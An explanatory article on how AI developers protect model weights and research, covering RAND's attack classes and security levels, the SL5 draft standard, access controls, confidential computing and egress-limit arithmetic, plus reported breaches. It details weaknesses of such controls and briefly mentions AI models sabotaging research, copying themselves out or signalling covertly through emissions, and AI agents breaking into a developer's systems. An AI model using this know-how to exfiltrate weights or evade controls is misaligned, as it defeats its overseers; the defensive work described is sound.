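# Security at AI developers: standards, access controls and incident response

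## What an AI developer has to protect, and from whom

Security at AI developers means protecting the models, research knowledge, data and computer systems of companies that build advanced AI, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google in the United States or Mistral in France. Most of it is ordinary information security, the same passwords, locked doors and software updates that a bank needs. The difference is that an AI developer's main asset is its model weights, the very long list of learned numbers that makes up a trained model. Anyone who copies the weights can run the model without its owner's restrictions, and criminals, rival companies and foreign states all have reasons to want them. Since 2026, developers have also had to keep their own AI agents (models that take a series of actions with tools such as a browser or a command line) out of systems the agents are not supposed to access.

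Security specialists sort possible harms into breaches of confidentiality, integrity and availability. Confidentiality means that only people with permission can read something, and an attacker who copies a model breaches it. Integrity means that nobody can alter something unnoticed, which fails if someone slips false examples into a model's training data. Availability means that a system works when its owner needs it, which an attacker can prevent by wiping the servers. The NotPetya malware did this to companies around the world in 2017. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 study by the American research organisation RAND that much later work in this field builds on, cites an estimate of more than $10 billion in damage from that attack.

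### The assets

- Model weights. A thief gets a working copy of the product. An intruder who can alter the weights, or the data behind them, can make a model slightly worse or make it misbehave on a chosen signal. Thiergart (2025), in *Security*, a talk by the co-lead of an industry task force on defence against states, warned that such sabotage can be very hard to detect and slow to show its effects. Outright loss matters less as long as backups exist, though every backup is one more copy to guard.
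- Algorithmic insights and code. Insights are the techniques, designs and know-how that improve AI systems, spread across code, documents and people's heads. Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a second RAND study, report that from 2012 to 2023 such improvements halved the computing power needed for a given level of language-model performance about every eight months. Theft hands that saving to a rival. In May 2026 a group called TeamPCP offered some 450 code repositories from Mistral, about five gigabytes, for $25,000. Mistral said that its core repositories were not among them, according to TechRadar's *Hackers threaten to leak Mistral files online*. The company also admitted that the attackers had briefly contaminated some of the software packages it gives to customers, so the incident damaged integrity as well as confidentiality.
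- Training data. Much of it comes from the public web or from commercial sellers, so the developer never had exclusive control of it. The sensitive part is what developers commission, such as human feedback on a model's answers. Mercor, a company that recruits people for this work, allegedly lost about four terabytes to hackers, according to Tom's Hardware's *How a cavalcade of blunders gave unauthorized users access to Claude Mythos*. Tampered training data produces a flawed model, and lost data means collecting it again.
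- Customer data. This covers conversations, uploaded documents and contact details, and its theft hurts people outside the company. Anthropic confirmed that AI agents run by a startup, Cathedral, had broken into some of its corporate systems. They reached personal data of staff and customers but no conversations with its model Claude and no model source code, according to Монахова, in *ИИ-агенты стороннего стартапа взломали Anthropic*, an article on a Russian business news site.
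- Credentials. Passwords, cryptographic keys and access tokens have little value in themselves, but they open everything else. The campaign that hit Mistral also compromised the computers of two OpenAI employees, and the attackers took credentials for some of OpenAI's code repositories. OpenAI replaced the affected security certificates and told users of its Mac applications to update, according to CNews' *Хакеры взломали и украли коды двух крупных разработчиков ИИ* (2026). If a company loses its own credentials, its staff cannot get into their systems.
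- Unreleased models. OpenAI has called unreleased weights "paramount to protect", in a blog post that Fierce Network's *Model weights are the heart of AI’s intelligence* quotes. Here even the ability to use the model is sensitive. Anthropic had limited its Claude Mythos model to selected organisations, reportedly because it is good at exploiting software flaws. A contractor's employee got in anyway and let colleagues in too. The group guessed where the model sat online, partly from naming habits that the Mercor breach had revealed, Tom's Hardware reported. Nobody in that episode copied any weights.

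### Why the weights get most of the attention

A model's weights are the product of all the computing power, data and design work that went into training it. RAND quotes reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, both from 2023. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda for the field, puts the cost of a frontier model (one at or near the best of its time) at hundreds of millions of dollars. Running a finished model costs almost nothing by comparison. In 2024, RAND estimated the cost at less than half a cent per thousand tokens, the word fragments that models read and write, so $1,000 of computing buys at least 200 million tokens. A thief also needs the model's architecture, the structure the weights fit into, but may be able to infer it from the weights. *CloakLM* (2026), a paper on protecting models in use, concludes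 that for many providers the trained model is the entire product, and that a competitor who obtains it can sell access to it at negligible extra cost.

Someone who steals a model's weights also escapes the developer's safeguards. Those that run on the developer's servers no longer apply, and further training can remove those built into the weights. *AI Security Priorities* raises the possibility of someone redistributing the unrestricted model at scale.

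Weights also get attention partly because a company can realistically guard them. They are in effect one very large file, running to terabytes for the biggest models, so a company can keep the copies few and has some chance of noticing when one moves. Most people who work with a model need only to send it questions and get answers, so they never need to read the file. An engineer can remember an architecture, which makes it harder to guard. The attention weights get does not show that they are more valuable than other secrets. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues argue that some insights are worth more than any single model, because they improve every model that the thief trains afterwards. But the thief needs chips, data and engineers to use those insights, whereas stolen weights work at once.

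Nobody can recall stolen weights. OpenAI could replace its certificates because a certificate works only as long as other systems accept it, but weights run offline on any sufficiently powerful computer. Every copy is as good as the original, and the developer cannot count the copies. Stolen code cannot be recalled either. TeamPCP offered to delete the Mistral files if the company paid, but no victim can check whether such a promise is kept. *Mistral denies a fresh security breach* (Amir, 2026) reported that code that looked a lot like the May material was on sale in September 2026, while Mistral denied a new breach.

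The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) found no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights as of December 2025. RAND counts one case, arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked irreversibly, citing press reports about Meta in 2023 and Mistral in 2024. The two counts are compatible if a leak by someone who already held a copy is not theft. Neither count is much evidence of how often states spy on AI developers. Many of the national security experts RAND interviewed said that the vast majority of the top-level state attacks they knew of had never become public.

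### Five classes of attack

RAND sorts attacking operations into five operational capacities, OC1 to OC5, and matches each with a security level of the same number.

| Class | People and time | Budget up to | Starting position | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | One person with limited expertise, several days | $1,000 | No infrastructure, no access | A hobbyist hacker |
| OC2 | One capable professional, several weeks | $10,000 | Own tools, no access | A professional hacker looking for easy targets |
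| OC3 | Ten experienced professionals, several months | $1 million | Major attack infrastructure, no access; or an insider with access but far fewer means | A well-known criminal group; a disgruntled employee |
| OC4 | 100 specialists, some of them in spying and physical operations, for a year | $10 million | Vast infrastructure, legal cover, intercepted communications | A routine operation by a foreign intelligence agency |
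| OC5 | 1,000 people with expertise years ahead of the public state of the art, for years | $1 billion | Infrastructure and access built over decades | One of the few operations that a leading cyber power ranks highest |

The classes describe operations, so the same criminal group can count as OC2 when it attacks many targets indiscriminately and as OC3 when it spends months on one company. OC3 also includes insiders, people with legitimate access who misuse it or act under pressure. They have little in common with a crime syndicate, but RAND groups the two because defending against either costs about the same.

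The budgets need careful reading because, as RAND points out, a state that already owns the tools pays much less for one more operation than the full cost of building them. The definitions also date from 2024, and Brass-Gershovich and colleagues reprinted them unchanged in 2026, although AI now does part of the work that they measure by number of people. In May 2025, Thiergart called it a milestone that someone had used OpenAI's o3 model to find an unknown flaw in the Linux operating system. Mozilla has since used Claude Mythos to find and patch more than 270 flaws in its Firefox browser, according to Tom's Hardware. An OC2 budget probably buys more today than it did when RAND wrote the definitions, though it is hard to say how much more.

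### Thirty-eight routes to the weights

For its 2024 study RAND interviewed 32 experts and compiled 38 attack vectors, or ways of getting at the weights. A route made the list if the team found a real case of it, if most of the experts who commented thought it new but likely, or if several experts vouched for cases that are not public. The routes fall into nine categories:

- running unauthorised code, for instance through a software flaw that nobody has patched (4 routes)
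- compromising existing credentials, for instance by tricking an employee into giving up a password (4)
- undermining the access control system itself, for instance through a weakness in its encryption (4)
- bypassing the main security system altogether, for instance through a wrongly configured database (3)
- attacks specific to AI, such as reconstructing weights from a model's answers (5)
- unusual access to data or networks, such as wiretaps (3)
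- physical access, from a doctored USB stick in the car park to a military takeover (7)
- supply chain attacks, through vendors, equipment or borrowed code (3)
- human intelligence, meaning bribery, extortion, planted job applicants and the like (5)

The experts mostly agreed about the digital routes and what weaker attackers can do. They disagreed widely about physical access, spying and what the strongest states can do. Their views on reconstructing weights from a model's answers ranged from very easy to obviously infeasible. Eight of the 38 routes are probably out of reach for attackers below OC4, so a company concerned only about criminals can address them later.

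Three of the routes show why a defence has to be broad. An attacker with a stolen credential can log in as an employee, as intruders did at the password manager LastPass after planting a keystroke recorder on an employee's home computer. An attacker can also avoid the main defences by finding a less secure copy, such as a backup or a file left over from training. Hackers took Uber's user data from such backups. A bribed employee can use valid access to take the data out, perhaps without knowing who is really paying. Stronger login checks help against a stolen credential, but they don't protect a forgotten backup outside the login system or stop a bribed employee who is authorised to log in.

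### What a security policy consists of

An effective security policy, such as one for hardware login keys, has a rule, a standard that makes the rule specific, a control that carries it out, and evidence that the control works.

A hardware key is a small device, often a USB stick, that stores a cryptographic secret and never gives it out. At login, the website sends a random challenge, the device signs it with a signature tied to the site's address, and the site checks the result. A victim can type a code from a text message or phone app into a fake login page, whose operator passes it to the real site within seconds. The real site would reject a signature made for the fake address, which is why specialists call hardware keys phishing-resistant. RAND mentions a criminal service that gets past ordinary two-step login for $400 a month, and the attacker who broke into Uber in 2022 talked his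 way past an authentication app.

A developer's policy might then look like this:

- Rule: nobody reaches the model weights, or the systems that grant access to them, without a phishing-resistant login.
- Standard: the rule covers a named list of accounts. Each person gets two keys that follow FIDO, the industry's specification for such devices. Text-message codes are off. Anyone who loses both keys comes in person with identification, and every exception has an owner and an end date.
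- Control: the login server refuses any other method for those accounts.
- Evidence: the server's current settings, login records that show which method each person used, the list of exceptions, and a test in which someone tries to get in with a password and a text-message code and fails.

RAND calls for hardware keys starting at the second of its five security levels, and for companies to enforce policies through code instead of relying on staff to comply starting at the third. It lists written policies that systems don't enforce as a separate route to the weights. In 2023 Microsoft exposed 38 terabytes of confidential data, including passwords and keys, because an access token gave more permission than intended. Of more than 20,000 data breaches on public record in the United States, over 11 per cent involved the organisation accidentally disclosing the information itself.

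Secondary ways to log in cause similar problems. Attackers got into the software company Citrix by trying common passwords through an old email protocol, which a company can easily overlook when it tightens its main login. The procedure for lost keys is another weak point, because a help desk that resets accounts over the telephone is open to the same deception that the keys were meant to stop. A test of the hardware-key policy should include a call to the help desk from someone who claims to have lost both keys.

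## Security levels: matching defences to attackers

RAND's five security levels, SL1 to SL5, list the safeguards a developer needs against each of the five classes of attack. General security frameworks have moved away from fixed levels and let each organisation set its own requirements. RAND considered that reasonable for a company whose failures hurt only itself. But two AI developers could prepare very differently for the same attacker, and if one got it wrong, the public might suffer part of the harm. By 2024 some developers had also promised to protect their more dangerous models better, but had not yet said which security measures that would require.

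### How RAND built the scale

RAND interviewed 32 experts. Fourteen held senior posts at leading AI companies, eight of them in security. Of the rest, six were government specialists in national security, six were prominent figures in the security industry, four were independent AI experts who had once worked at such companies, and two specialised in insider threats. The 14 company staff worked for businesses that would have to pay for the measures, but they also knew best how the companies' systems worked.

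For each attack route and each class of attacker, RAND asked how likely a single operation was to succeed. A score of 1 means a chance of up to 20 per cent, and each further point adds 20 percentage points, so a 5 means more than 80 per cent. RAND fixed the conditions so that everyone was answering the same question:

- The target is an average technology company with SL1 defences. If the route consists of beating one particular defence, the company has that defence too.
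- An attack succeeds if it brings the attacker closer to the weights, even if it takes further attacks to get them out.
- The estimate covers willingness as well as ability, since an attacker may hold back because of cost or risk.
- The score describes whichever member of the class is best at that attack. This matters most for OC3, the most mixed class.

The experts then commented on draft scores and debated them in workshops. Most commented on fewer than half of the routes, and some gave ranges or remarks instead of numbers. The published scores are therefore RAND's rounded impression of the experts' opinions. RAND set aside an expert's claim only when known cases contradicted it.

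RAND introduces each safeguard at the lowest security level whose attackers score above 1 on the route it blocks. Bribing an employee scores 1 for OC1 and OC2, 4 for OC3 and OC4, and 5 for OC5, so a programme against insiders starts at SL3. An attacker can also put pressure on the company, for instance by investing in it and then demanding access. That scores 1 up to OC3, 3 for OC4 and 5 for OC5, so RAND recommends that companies vet their investors from SL4.

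A score of 1 does not mean that an attack is impossible. If one attempt has a 10 per cent chance of success, the chance that at least one of ten independent attempts works is about 65 per cent. RAND makes the same point but does not give this calculation. A company that attracts many attackers of one class may therefore be exposed to an attack route that the rule does not address until a higher level. RAND also adjusted the levels by hand, through several rounds of expert comment, to allow for measures that depend on each other and for the need for backup defences, so the scores alone are not enough to reconstruct the levels.

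### From SL1 to SL5

Each level includes everything in the levels below it.

| Level | What it should achieve | Security team | Independent layers of defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Likely stops amateurs (OC1) | May be one person | No set number |
| SL2 | Likely stops most opportunistic professionals (OC2) | Qualified people on call day and night | No set number |
| SL3 | Likely stops crime syndicates and insiders (OC3) | Two dozen people or 5 per cent of staff, whichever is more | 2 |
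| SL4 | Likely stops most standard operations by leading state attackers (OC4) | About 100 people, at least ten with hands-on experience of state-level attacks | 4 |
| SL5 | Could plausibly claim to stop most top-priority state operations (OC5) | As SL4, plus a dedicated team that hunts for unknown flaws | 8 |

A company gets much of SL1 by using modern computers and a large cloud provider, whose data centres already have guards. It also encrypts the weights, logs who accesses them, and requires a second login step for staff with sensitive access. At this level, that step can be a text message. The company installs software updates within two weeks, or a month if they are difficult. These measures don't slow staff down much. RAND advises companies at this stage against building their own security tools, because these are more likely to add vulnerabilities than to fix them.

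SL2 mostly means applying basic security measures everywhere. The weights may no longer be stored on laptops, only on servers. Staff confirm sensitive actions with a hardware key, either every time or whenever about a minute has passed since they last did so. Updates reach staff devices within seven days and production systems within 21. An accredited outside firm must try to break in before the company may call the system secure, and the security team sends staff fake phishing messages to see who falls for them. These measures cause frequent small interruptions. SL2 includes no specific measures against insiders, who are one of the biggest risks to a company at this level.

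At SL3, the company has to assume that the attacker is already inside or knows of a flaw that nobody else has found. RAND mainly recommends reducing what can be attacked. The weights stay in a few central places, researchers cannot make their own copies, and even authorised staff work through software that makes copying hard. At least two people approve any change to sensitive code. Everyone gets a background check, and people with access to the weights go through extensive screening every six months. The outside testers now get the source code and an employee's login so that they can simulate an insider attack. Research starts to slow noticeably at this level. A security review can delay a sensitive action for some time, and popular tools for debugging models and studying their inner workings require the full access to the weights that SL3 forbids.

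At SL4, the company assumes that attackers may be years ahead of public knowledge. At the most critical points it no longer trusts software or general-purpose hardware to enforce limits, so it uses special equipment, such as cables that can carry only so much data. It also uses confidential computing, which keeps the weights encrypted and out of reach of the machine's operators during processing. Changes to the code that guards the weights wait at least 24 hours, so that more people have a chance to block them. RAND suspected that standard cloud services could not meet these requirements. It also expected popular machine-learning platforms to fail the software review because they depend on so much outside code. The company would then have to secure them at great effort or write its own. The security team can veto product decisions, including commercially important ones.

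At SL5, weights that are not in production use sit on a network with no connection to the outside world. Armed guards protect the area, and nobody works on the system alone. If someone loses a key, the data it protects is permanently lost. Staff may not plug in an outside device to diagnose a breakdown, even if the downtime is expensive. For models that serve customers, RAND proposed sealed devices that hold the weights and answer queries but cannot output the weights, though it knew of no existing device of this kind. RAND concluded in 2024 that achieving SL5 was "currently not possible" and that companies would probably need help from the national security community. It had left out measures that required new research, so it saw the remaining gap mainly as unfinished development work.

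Having independent layers, as the table requires, is stricter than having several defences, because each layer has to keep the weights safe even if all the others have failed completely. Testers attack each layer separately, and if one fails, the whole system fails the test. RAND asks for more layers at higher levels because state attackers know of many unpatched flaws. Suppose an attacker has an even chance of beating any one layer. The attacker would get through two layers one time in four, four layers one time in 16, and eight layers one time in 256. These odds hold only if the layers are independent. If one administrator's account can switch off all eight, the protection is closer to that of a single layer.

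### Where the experts disagreed

The experts largely agreed on SL1 and SL2. Some wanted SL3 to be slightly stricter and others slightly looser. They disagreed much more about SL4 and SL5. Some held that the SL3 measures were enough to stop every attacker, while others held that no system could ever seriously hinder an OC5 operation. If the first group is right, SL4 and SL5 waste a great deal of money and research time. If the second is right, SL5 can't provide the one thing that sets it apart from SL4, which is serious protection against OC5 operations. Public evidence can't settle this because few of the strongest attacks become public.

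The most controversial measures were those that would most harm productivity, collaboration and company culture. Some experts insisted that weights cannot be secure unless the number of people with access falls drastically, for instance to the low tens. Others thought such a cut unnecessary, unfeasible or unjustified. Experts also argued heatedly over limits on how fast data can leave the systems that hold the weights. Some thought these limits extremely useful, with almost no downside, while others thought them ineffective and very harmful to legitimate work.

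The experts overwhelmingly agreed on the value of modern, well-built basic infrastructure, without which a security team can't monitor much or respond properly. They also overwhelmingly agreed that confidential computing was the next strategic step, although in mid-2024 the technology was not ready for production. In general, though, they agreed more on which measures belong in a level than on which ones provide most of the protection, so the scale doesn't show whether a company with, say, two thirds of the SL3 list in place has nearly all of the protection or very little of it.

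A security level is therefore a poor guarantee. RAND presents the levels as benchmarks, or estimates of the minimum a system would need, and says that they are neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime. A company that truthfully claims SL3 has installed a list of measures, but the claim that they would stop a crime syndicate is a forecast. RAND uses the word "likely" for the first four levels and the more cautious "could plausibly be claimed" for SL5. The forecast also covers only the theft of weights, so it is of little use for judging protection against sabotage. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues had to draw up a separate five-level scale for research knowledge, starting from its own set of 44 attack routes.

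The levels are more reliable for finding weaknesses. A company may reach the goal of a level by other means, so one missing measure proves little. But a company that repeatedly falls short of the list probably cannot stop the attackers the level is meant for. RAND's interviewees generally understood that many organisations already had many of the lower-level measures.

### The SL5 Standard

RAND advises companies to get one level working properly before spending money on the next, because the costs rise steeply. The exception is a company that needs to climb several levels within a few years, which should start on the slowest measures right away. In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Nevo, the RAND study's lead author, has since proposed a national effort to reach the top level.

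The SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group founded in March 2025, is trying to work out in detail what SL5 would require. Its participants include decision-makers at AI companies, data centre operators, chip providers and national security leaders, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*. The group wants leading developers to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to activate it within six months of deciding they need it. It has published a first draft, version 0.1, as *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026). The people thanked in the draft include OpenAI's chief information security officer, Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer and a former cybersecurity director of the US National Security Agency, though the draft notes that they do not necessarily endorse all of it.

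The draft assumes an OC5 attacker, and its main case is a company close to fully automating AI research. Such a company would earn more from using its best models internally than from selling access to them, and foreign states would have strong reasons to steal the models or hold the company back. The focus on internal use makes the problem easier in one respect, because the network the draft describes, for development, training and internal use, has no outside connections. RAND had to find a way to serve customers over the internet from an SL5 system.

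In other respects the draft covers more than RAND did. It protects research, software, and model inputs and outputs as well as weights, and it covers integrity and availability as well as confidentiality. It also counts AI models as a kind of insider if they sabotage research or try to copy themselves out. Many defences against states would also help against such models, but version 0.1 contains no measures specific to them.

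The draft is an overlay on NIST SP 800-53, the US government's general catalogue of controls. It covers 43 controls in 10 families, the largest being system and communications protection (11 controls) and supply chain (9). Many controls in the catalogue have blanks for the user to fill in, and the overlay fills them in. For example, one control requires access control vestibules, small spaces between two interlocking doors that stop people from slipping in behind an employee, at locations the organisation chooses. The overlay specifies every entrance and exit of the protected zone. An organisation that already uses the catalogue can easily see what is new. The 43 controls are only the ones that take years to prepare, and to reach SL5 a company would also need most controls from existing high-security baselines.

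Thiergart and colleagues divide the work into five streams:

- Network. The protected network has no outside connections, but it can join several sites through encrypted links. Each link needs two encryption devices from different manufacturers, so that a flaw in one does not expose the traffic. Inside the network, the weights sit in still more isolated enclaves, each confined to a single facility. Only tested and signed code runs there, and a physical limit on outgoing data is supposed to make theft too slow to be worthwhile, even if nobody notices the attempt.
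- Physical. The buildings follow the American rules for rooms in which intelligence staff handle secrets. Walls, floor and ceiling form a continuous barrier, windows are banned unless safety codes demand them, and no wireless device may come in. Electronic equipment gives off faint radio signals that a spy can read, so the rooms need shielding. The racks that process the weights get their own shielding as well, which must weaken signals by 100 decibels, a factor of ten billion in power. The draft adds that an advanced AI model could perhaps use such signals to communicate secretly.
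- Machine. The AI chips have to protect the weights even if an attacker controls the computer they are plugged into. They refuse that computer access to their memory, encrypt what they send each other, run only signed code and resist physical tampering. Existing products fall short. On NVIDIA's Blackwell chips, the protection of memory still depends partly on the computer's main processor, and commercial designs do not try to withstand physical attacks.
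- Personnel. Every job gets one of five sensitivity levels, and vetting and monitoring increase with the level. Only people at the highest level may enter the protected zone without an escort, and two authorised people must be present at all times.
- Supply chain. Companies check their suppliers and inspect hardware for tampering and counterfeits. The draft treats outside data in much the same way, since training data can carry a hidden attack just as a chip can. New data waits in a separate staging area until it has passed screening.

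Buildings and chips come first in preparing for SL5 because no company can add them quickly. Chip makers need years to develop security features and have to design them in before production starts, so a developer has to request the features it wants while the design can still change. Shielding that belongs in a data centre's walls also has to be planned before construction. A company that already has the building and the chips could conceivably switch to SL5 within six months, but without them it would first have to wait years.

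According to the draft, private vetting is unlikely to keep out the agents of a determined state, because companies can use only information that private parties may lawfully obtain. Governments may therefore have to help, possibly under new laws. The draft also describes screening data for hidden attacks as an open research problem, since the best current methods do not stop sophisticated attackers. It still requires the screening, along with spending on research that may not pay off.

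The third major question is whether long-distance links between weight enclaves could ever be safe enough against states, and Thiergart and colleagues ask for evidence on this. Their rules don't let enclaves connect to each other directly, and any transfer above the data limit has to travel on encrypted physical media. This could be expensive for developers, because it could rule out training one model across several sites unless someone finds a way to do it with, for example, one delivery of drives a day. Thiergart and colleagues have not yet set the data limit, which depends on the size of the model and the attackers the company expects.

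Each AI company decides which of its models are capable enough to need SL5, and its own chief security officer or site manager certifies the buildings. RAND did not insist on government accreditation either, but the draft lists an open question about whether self-certification offers any real assurance. It is also unclear whether chips that meet the requirements will be on sale in time, which depends on manufacturers that neither the task force nor the AI companies control.

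## Controlling access to model weights

An engineer who fine-tunes a model, training it further on new examples, needs to use the weights but doesn't need a copy of the file. A company with good access control checks the engineer and their laptop, requires a colleague to approve temporary access, and lets the engineer work only through a restricted interface. It then logs and reviews what happened. RAND's detailed lists of safeguards cover all of these steps. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes the security measures the company says it introduced with its Claude Opus 4 model.

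### One request from start to finish

The engineer logs in with a hardware key, so a stolen password is not enough to get in. But after login, the browser keeps a token that marks the user as logged in, and malware on the laptop can copy that token or act through the open session. This is a good reason for RAND's rule that staff touch the key again for each sensitive action, including changes to the security settings, or after about a minute's pause. Malware can still wait until the engineer touches the key for their own work and use that touch.

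The login server also checks the laptop. It refuses any machine that the company doesn't manage, that has missed updates, or that lacks the company's monitoring software. At SL3, RAND shortens the deadline for critical updates to two days on staff devices and seven on production systems. It also applies the entry conditions to every device on the network, including printers and thermostats. The check stops an attacker who has valid credentials but has to use them from another computer. It does little against someone who has taken over an approved laptop through an unknown flaw, because that laptop is up to date and passes. A compromised operating system can also send false reports about its condition, so the check is stronger if a separate security chip signs a record of the software that loaded at startup.

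Under the rule of least privilege, each person or program gets only the access its task needs. An authorized engineer on an approved laptop might still have to request permission to fine-tune one model for two hours. At SL1, a few broad roles such as "engineering" are enough. At SL2, the security team tracks which people, devices and programs can reach what, and removes permissions that nobody needs any more. At SL3, nobody has permanent access to the weights. If 100 people each needed access for two hours a week, temporary permissions would keep their accounts open for a total of 200 hours a week, compared with 16,800 under permanent access. This advantage disappears if people can renew access with one click and nobody checks why they need it, or if automated programs keep permanent permissions because they run day and night.

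Multi-party authorisation requires at least two people to approve a sensitive action, so an intruder who has taken over an engineer's account can't approve their own request for access. Anthropic said in 2025 that any employee who needs access to the weights must use a physical key, give a reason and get a second person's approval at the time of the request. The permission expires automatically. RAND recommends multi-party authorisation for sensitive code and for copying the weights. Several people, including an executive such as the chief information security officer, would have to approve each copy of the full weights, for instance when setting up a new data centre.

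Multi-party authorisation can fail without anyone noticing. An approver who sees dozens of routine requests a week may stop reading them, and a dishonest engineer can give a plausible reason for a request. RAND is more worried about ways to bypass the rule, such as a command that forces a change through or a route to the files that avoids the approval tool. There is also pressure to save time on reviews. Anthropic, for example, uses its model Claude to help review routine code changes, especially in less sensitive files.

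With permission granted, the engineer still can't read the weights at SL3. RAND offers three kinds of interface that let people work with the weights without being able to copy them easily:

- Reviewed functions. The engineer can call only functions that the security team has certified as hard to abuse. For ordinary use, text goes in and text comes out. For fine-tuning, one function runs data forward through the model and another sends corrections back. The review has to consider repeated use. A function that returns a single weight looks harmless, but a program can call it until it has all of them.
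- A workspace with capped output. The engineer may run any code next to the weights, but only a trickle of data can leave. This suits research that nobody can plan in advance. RAND would limit it to 100 people.
- An isolated room. The engineer has full access on a computer without any outside connection, and guards keep storage devices from entering or leaving. RAND would limit this to 50 people. It is the most flexible option, but it is expensive and hard to expand, and it becomes less reliable as recording devices get smaller.

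A separate group of at most 20 people may make copies.

Everything the engineer does goes into a log. At SL1, the log shows which account accessed the weights and when. At SL2, it covers all sensitive actions, and the system accepts new entries but no edits, so an intruder can't alter the record afterwards. At SL4, the entries travel over a one-way link to a separate network, so even someone who controls the original system can't change them. However, a log doesn't stop a theft, and it doesn't cover routes that nobody thought to record.

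The log is useful only if someone reviews it. At SL3, security staff read a sample of what went in and out, while software looks for unusual volumes, long connections or output that isn't readable text. The software has to add up activity across sessions and users, because a thief can spread the theft over many small sessions. At SL4, RAND calls for an alarm on any communication that doesn't match a short list of known uses. This catches more, but research constantly produces new kinds of activity, and someone has to investigate each one.

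### Measures behind the request

These steps protect only the copies the company knows about, so it needs a central inventory of where each copy is, who is responsible for it and when it should be deleted. At SL2, RAND accepts that the internal network may hold untracked copies, but its rules still apply to them. The company must either prevent copies that break the rules or regularly search its network for them. In May 2025, Thiergart said that weights were sometimes still on researchers' own machines and laptops, though she expected this to become less common.

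If a copy of the weights leaks, a hidden mark could show which copy it was. Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026), in *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft*, embedded a short code for time and place in one layer of a model's weights. The code took a tenth of a second to compute, and they could still read it without errors after training the model further. They did not test whether a thief could deliberately remove it.

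The company encrypts each copy of the weights, using keys of at least 256 bits from SL2 onwards, and stores the keys in a separate key management system. Someone who steals a disk or finds an old backup can't use the weights without the key. If nobody can physically retrieve a backup, the company can make it unreadable by destroying its key. However, the key management system becomes an attractive target, because anyone who can get it to release a key doesn't have to break the encryption.

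Older company networks often trusted any device inside them, so an intruder could use one infected laptop to reach almost everything. A zero-trust design checks the user, device and permission for every request, including those from inside the company network. RAND ties its first four security levels to the four stages of a zero-trust maturity model from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, which run from "Traditional" to "Optimal". The main weakness of a zero-trust design is the central system that makes the access decisions, because an intruder who controls it can approve any request.

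Allowlisting blocks every program that is not on an approved list. Anthropic was using it on staff devices by May 2025 and said that, together with its monitoring software, it blocks less sophisticated malware. The company also said the industry has found such controls particularly effective against unauthorised or malicious software. These controls are weaker against an attacker who uses programs already on the machine. An approved programming tool, for example, will run any script it is given. RAND also recommends frequently comparing the software in use with a read-only reference copy, which can reveal that someone has altered an approved program.

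Finally, staff need a way in if the approval system breaks down during an outage. A common solution is an emergency account with sealed credentials. Using it alerts several people, the access expires within hours, and someone who was not involved reviews every action afterwards. However, an attacker can exploit the account by causing or faking an emergency. RAND allows less emergency access at higher security levels, and at SL5 nobody may break a security rule even while the service is down. In less strict systems, exceptions build up. Anthropic listed "resolving and reducing exceptions and bypasses to our controls" among the work it still had to do.

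### Confidential computing

Encryption protects weights on a disk or a cable, but a chip has to decrypt them before it can calculate with them. On an ordinary server, anyone with full control of the machine can read them at that moment. Confidential computing is meant to prevent this. The hardware sets aside a protected area, called a trusted execution environment, whose memory the rest of the machine can't read. A typical session works like this:

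1. The hardware loads the program that will run the model and computes a fingerprint of it, a short number that changes if anyone alters the program.
2. The hardware signs the fingerprint, together with a fresh random number from the company's key server, using a secret that the manufacturer built in. This is attestation. The random number prevents an attacker from replaying an old signature.
3. The key server checks the signature and compares the fingerprint with its list of approved programs. If both are correct, it sends the decryption key in a form that only this protected area can open.
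4. The program decrypts the weights in protected memory, runs the model and sends out only the answer.

RAND calls for a stricter arrangement in which the protected area generates the key itself and never releases it, so the key cannot be stolen from another system. The program running there must also be unable to output the weights or the key. That requirement is hard to meet because attestation only shows which program is running, and a company can approve a flawed program.

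Confidential computing requires the company to trust the chip maker, since anyone who obtained the built-in secrets could fake the chips' signatures. How long a calculation takes can reveal information about the data, so RAND wants calculations at SL5 to take the same time whatever the weights are. Confidential computing doesn't stop a user from misusing the permitted interface.

The most serious known gap in confidential computing on AI chips is protection against physical attack. RAND noted in 2024 that the technology had no such protection, and the SL5 Task Force found the same weakness in commercial designs in its 2026 draft. The task force judges products against the strongest attackers, so a chip that falls short may still stop criminals.

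Anthropic's 2025 account does not mention confidential computing, but it does not list all of the company's security measures. A developer that uses the technology in 2026 can expect some protection from an intruder who has taken over the server's software, but has little reason to rely on it against a technician who can physically open the machine. This limitation matters particularly to a company that rents its computers.

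### Egress limits

An egress limit caps how much data can leave a protected system in a given time. Weights are unusual among trade secrets in being so large that this can work. If S is the size of the file and R is the rate at which data can leave, the time needed to remove it is

T = S / R.

A one-terabyte model can be copied out over a connection of 10 gigabits a second in about 13 minutes, which is probably too fast for anyone to react. If outbound traffic is limited to 100 kilobytes a second, copying the model takes about 116 days. The limit holds even if the attacker has valid credentials and has beaten every other control, provided the attacker can't change the limit. This is why RAND recommends that hardware enforce it at SL4. RAND also recommends placing a harmless program next to the weights that repeatedly tries to copy itself to the internet, to test whether the isolation works.

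The calculation makes three uncertain assumptions: that the thief needs the whole file, has only one route for copying it out, and can use all of the permitted traffic.

At 100 kilobytes a second, copying a one-terabyte model takes 116 days, but only 29 if there are four exits and each has its own limit. It is easy to make the mistake of limiting each exit without limiting the total, and RAND's own examples contain a version of it. For the capped workspace, RAND suggests a total output of less than 1 per cent of the weights a year, but also suggests that each researcher could have a quota of one gigabyte a month, with perhaps 50 accounts getting one. A single researcher would need 83 years to remove a terabyte, but all 50 accounts together could remove 600 gigabytes a year, or 60 per cent of the model. An attacker is unlikely to control 50 accounts, but controlling the program that counts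 the quotas might be enough.

Compression has a larger effect. RAND advised companies to assume that an attacker needs a tenth of the file or less, because models work tolerably well with less precise weights and part of a model may be dangerous by itself. Brown and colleagues argue that this may be too optimistic. A company's compressed model must still run quickly, but a thief can compress it much further and then repair the damage with more training. They claim that compression of 16 to 100 times is possible with little loss. Compression of 16 times would cut the 116 days to about a week.

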